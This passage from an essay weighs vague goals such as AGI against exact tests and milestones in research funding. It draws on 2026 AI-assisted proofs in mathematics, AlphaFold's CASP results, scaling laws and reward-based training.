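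The management scholar Nicolai Foss makes a similar case about science policy in *Grand Challenges, Pasteur's Quadrant, and the Knowledge Problem*. He accepts that practical problems can inspire great science, as they did for Louis Pasteur, but denies that governments can therefore tell in advance which problems will lead to discoveries. He sees Apollo as an engineering project and no guide to finding knowledge that doesn't yet exist. He adds that people can see the successes of directed research but not the discoveries scientists would have made if they had been free to work on something else.

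That last argument applies equally to undirected research. Foss mentions quantum mechanics and information theory as advances whose uses nobody foresaw, but he doesn't count the curious scientists who found nothing of value, or the cures that a better-directed program might have produced. Information theory is also an awkward example for him, because Claude Shannon developed it at Bell Labs, where a telephone company paid mathematicians partly because it wanted to send more messages over its lines.

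The two camps disagree less if researchers can use a test to judge results without letting it steer the search. Lehman and Stanley's program ignored the goal when selecting robots to breed from, but it still checked whether each robot had finished within five units of the goal to determine when to stop. Medicine often works this way. Regulators let chemists choose where to look for a drug, but require a trial with a stated measure before a company can sell it. A government could similarly let AI researchers explore freely and still require exact tests of reliability before anyone uses the result in a hospital.

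Under that arrangement, funders have to choose whom to support before there are any results. Novelty alone is a poor guide, as it was in the maze without outer walls. Someone has to rule out unproductive directions, and a loosely worded goal may be enough for that. "Machines that can learn many things" excludes much of computer science without specifying a route. Used this way, a vague goal would limit where researchers search but would not be used to score their progress. AI companies have seldom used AGI so loosely, because they also have to show investors progress and so turn to benchmarks.

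The disagreement is sharpest over urgent work. A funder can let a hundred biologists follow their curiosity and be content if five make important, unexpected discoveries. But someone responsible for preventing AI agents from breaking out of a test environment needs that particular problem solved, preferably before the next model is ready, so they need an objective even if progress toward it is hard to measure. The evidence from the lemonade stand and the phone company suggests setting early milestones for what the team must learn, and setting the pass mark for the finished safeguard later.

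## What AI research has produced while aiming at general intelligence

Defenders of AGI as a goal can cite results in mathematics from 2026. Companies that wanted AI to be good at almost everything built models that answered questions mathematicians had stated exactly, in one case more than 150 years earlier. The companies hadn't written these questions, so they couldn't have made them easy.

The first well-known case came in May, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about Paul Erdős's problem of how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning model that nobody had trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. A company that had set out to solve Erdős's problem would probably have built something narrower, roughly as Lehman and Stanley's stepping-stone argument predicts. Three results from October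 and November are stronger evidence, because experts had long considered the problems among the hardest in their fields.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann stated a hypothesis about where a certain function, now called the zeta function, equals zero. Its main use is to control errors in counting prime numbers. Mathematicians have a standard estimate of how many primes there are up to a number x. If the hypothesis is true, then for x above 2,657 the estimate is wrong by less than

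√x · ln x / (8π)

For x = 10¹², this allows an error of about 1.1 million in a count of 37.6 billion. The actual error is 38,263, but checking individual cases could not prove the bound for every x.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20 that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his announcement. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof builds on an argument that settles an easier version of the hypothesis by counting how many times over a function vanishes at a point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this, so Claude suggested imitating it with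 a very long chain of operations called theta lifts.

Alpöge's timeline starts on October 6, when OpenAI published a related result, and ends on November 16, so his work also drew on a competitor's mathematics. Claude had attempted the hypothesis before and failed, but Anthropic reported that the attempt produced a different new result as a by-product.

The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement matches what Riemann meant, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to his own checks and to a version of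 about 76,000 lines that Anthropic staff posted five days later.

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize such problems partly because a solution should require new mathematics. Even solving the Riemann hypothesis is therefore partly a proxy for developing new mathematics. A proof passes the test as soon as the computer accepts it, but mathematicians also want to understand its ideas, which takes longer. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but thirteen steps still lack a full written proof.

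### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two of them is one of the most common operations in computing. The obvious method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks of a large matrix reduces the total to about n^2.81 steps, since log₂ 7 is about 2.81. This raised the question of how low the exponent could go. By 2024 researchers had reached about 2.371, and many expected the limit to be 2.

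OpenAI proved in 2026 that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. One of its models found a method with that exponent, which the company released on October 2, and then a proof that no method has a lower one, which the company released on November 24 with a Lean version of the main result. For n = 10,000, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion, though this comparison ignores constant factors, which can be enormous. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the second proof, which works by contradiction. If a faster method existed, applying it repeatedly could shrink networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, until the networks were smaller than a separate theorem allows.

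People had posed the question, and several then worked on the answer. Rafael Pass found an independent proof of the October result, and three other researchers extended it to every number system in which division works. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the method for human readers.

This result bears on how to write milestones. If a funder had asked experts in 2020 for an exact target, they might well have proposed a proof that the exponent is 2, and every team would have failed, however good its work. The goal "find the exponent" would have been just as easy to judge without assuming the answer.

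### The Unique Games Conjecture

In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture about puzzles in which each item needs one of several colors. Each rule connects two items, and the color of one determines the color of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find, because choosing one item's color determines the colors of everything connected to it. Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes extremely hard when nearly all the rules, but not all, can hold at once. With enough colors, a computer would struggle even to distinguish such a puzzle from one in which hardly any rules can hold at once.

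Khot's conjecture matters because it implies limits on how well fast methods can solve many other problems. One such problem is splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always finds a split with at least 87.8% of the best possible number of links. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more if, as nearly all experts assume, some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

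OpenAI released a proof on October 6 among hundreds of other results. The company said that most of these came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years, found that the model had invented a strange new kind of code for it. She complained that the paper was impossible to read without AI help (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). She used another OpenAI model to piece together its scattered claims.

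Human experts had also been making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when rumors of the proof spread in September. Aaronson says that many of his colleagues had been getting close to another of the released results, in quantum computing. People might have found some of these proofs within a few years, but a week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035.

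Those forecasts support the case for a vague goal. A program with specified milestones needs planners who can see roughly how to reach them, and almost nobody expected these results. But OpenAI and Anthropic chose which successes to announce, and readers who see only the solved problems can't tell how many the models attempted. This objection applies less to the Riemann hypothesis because people had named it for decades as a test of very advanced AI.

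### AlphaFold and a test fixed in advance

DeepMind's best-known scientific success came from a very different approach. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and its function depends on the shape it folds into. In 1994 John Moult and colleagues started a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) to find out how well anyone could predict that shape. Every two years, laboratories that have measured new structures hold back the results while teams submit predictions. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements, without knowing which team made each prediction.

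The main score is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids placed within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a meter) of their measured position, P₂ the percentage within two, and so on. If those percentages are 70, 90, 98 and 100, the score is 89.5. Moult regarded about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

DeepMind's AlphaFold won the CASP protein structure prediction contest in 2018. The team then largely rebuilt the system, and in 2020 it reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, far higher than in 2018. Two of its leaders, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold can't write an email or prove a theorem. Its designers built it around knowledge of protein geometry and trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that other scientists had measured and shared over five decades.

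The goal of AGI deserves some credit for AlphaFold, since DeepMind's founders had used it to raise money and hire staff. But CASP determined what the AlphaFold team worked on and when it could claim success. AlphaFold shows that a lab pursuing a vague goal can still do some of its best work on an exact one. The general models can handle a wider range of problems, so OpenAI could release hundreds of mathematical results at once without designing a new system for each.

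### What labs work toward each day

Engineers adjust a model using numbers they can measure within hours or days, since they can't do it by asking whether the model is closer to AGI. The first of these numbers is prediction error. During the early stage of training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token. Its error, called the loss, is lower when it gives the correct token a higher probability.

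Scaling laws are formulas that forecast this error before a company pays for a large training run. A widely used one comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the error that would remain however large the model became. Hoffmann's group trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model, the formula gives an error of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Multiplying both N and D by ten takes about a hundred times as much computing and lowers the predicted error to 1.81.

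This looks like a poor return, and the formula can't be used to predict which new abilities the extra spending will produce. It is useful because a lab can compare the forecast with the result. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. The formula is still only a fit to past experiments, and researchers who reanalyzed Hoffmann's data in 2024 got noticeably different constants.

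In a later stage of training, engineers reward models for completing tasks. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a simple version in January 2025. The model attempts the same problem several times, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Each attempt receives

A = (r − m) / s

where r is its reward, m the average reward for the group and s the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right and each earns 1 point, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43. The right attempts then score about +1.7 and the wrong ones −0.6, and training makes the methods behind the right ones more likely. DeepSeek's model went from 15.6% to 71% on a mathematics competition this way. Its makers say they want AGI, but the program that graded the answers needed no definition of it.

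Some rewards are less exact. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's team for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, used general-purpose methods on tasks that are hard to check automatically. Companies also use precise problems to test what their models can do. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it evaluates models on open research problems during development, and that it found the Erdős result this way.

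| Target | Measure | Pass mark | Deadline | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASP | Distance from measured positions | About 90, informally | Every two years | Independent assessors |
| Prediction error | Loss on new text | The scaling forecast | End of the training run | The lab |
| Task reward | Success on assigned tasks | Usually none; higher is better | None | A program, another model or people |
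| AGI | Several rival ones | None agreed | None | None for the field |

In Geoffrey Irving's comparison, AGI was like the Bay Area seen from New York, and researchers steered mostly by these measures along the way. The vague goal mattered more for larger decisions, such as training one model on every kind of text instead of building separate systems for law and medicine.

Two people with very different views of AI agree on how much testing matters. Gary Marcus praised OpenAI's mathematics but noted that most real decisions lack the right-or-wrong feedback and endless practice problems that mathematics offers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears that advanced AI will cause human extinction, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including AI research, in a post that Mowshowitz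 quotes. If they are right, the labs' methods will make the most progress where somebody can write a good test, and the parts of general intelligence that nobody knows how to test may lag behind.

### A research intern by September 2026

OpenAI has also set itself targets with dates. In October 2025 Sam Altman said that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern, running on hundreds of thousands of chips, by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal." It was much easier to hold the company to these targets than to AGI, but the announcement didn't include a test of whether a system could do either job.

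When the first target date arrived, OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated September 21, that a model it had begun training on August 28 had already resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. No human intern could do that. But an intern in an AI lab also has to run experiments, notice when a result looks wrong and report failures honestly, and proofs are little evidence of those skills. Whether OpenAI met its target therefore depends on what the intern's job includes, which OpenAI would have had to define beforehand.

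The amount of human help also varies. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a digest of reactions to the proof, includes an entry contrasting Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results. The year's most famous proof was therefore weaker evidence of an automated researcher than many lesser proofs were.

### Would companies have built general models anyway?

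The mathematical results show that labs aiming at generality can do important science, but not that they needed that goal, because companies also had good commercial reasons to build general models. Suppose a specialized language system costs $50 million to develop for each product, and a general one that works for all of them costs $1 billion. A company that wants more than 20 products saves money by building the general one, even if it has no interest in AGI. It can also sell access to customers whose needs it never studied.

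Much of the technology also came from narrower work. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. They tested it mainly on machine translation, which had a standard score and an obvious commercial use. By 2019, Google was using a transformer trained on general text to improve its search results.

The goal of AGI probably affected the timing. Google had the transformer and far more money than OpenAI, but OpenAI kept enlarging a single text predictor and found that it could do tasks nobody had trained it for. People who believed in general intelligence had more reason to take that risk than managers who had to improve search. Any estimate of how many years this saved is a guess. Anthropic complicates the argument further, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". But he describes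 powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which is broad enough to serve as the same kind of goal.

It is even harder to judge what the money would have achieved elsewhere. Research has concentrated on deep learning, and nobody can observe what other projects would have produced with the researchers or computing power they lost as a result. AlphaFold suggests that specialized systems can be excellent value when a field has good data and an agreed test. But few fields have both, so building fifty systems like it might have been impossible.

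### From results to users

Some of the mathematical results were immediately useful to other mathematicians. Hundreds of papers had worked out what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, and those conclusions are now theorems. The effects outside mathematics are much smaller so far. Maier writes that the new exponent will not change practical computing, because it describes how the number of operations grows for extremely large matrices.

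Even a mathematician may have trouble using a result. In a paper Torres describes, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the written argument in OpenAI's September proof about fluid flow does not match the version the computer checked. The theorem is proved, but someone who studies the written version to learn the method may be studying a different argument from the one that was checked.
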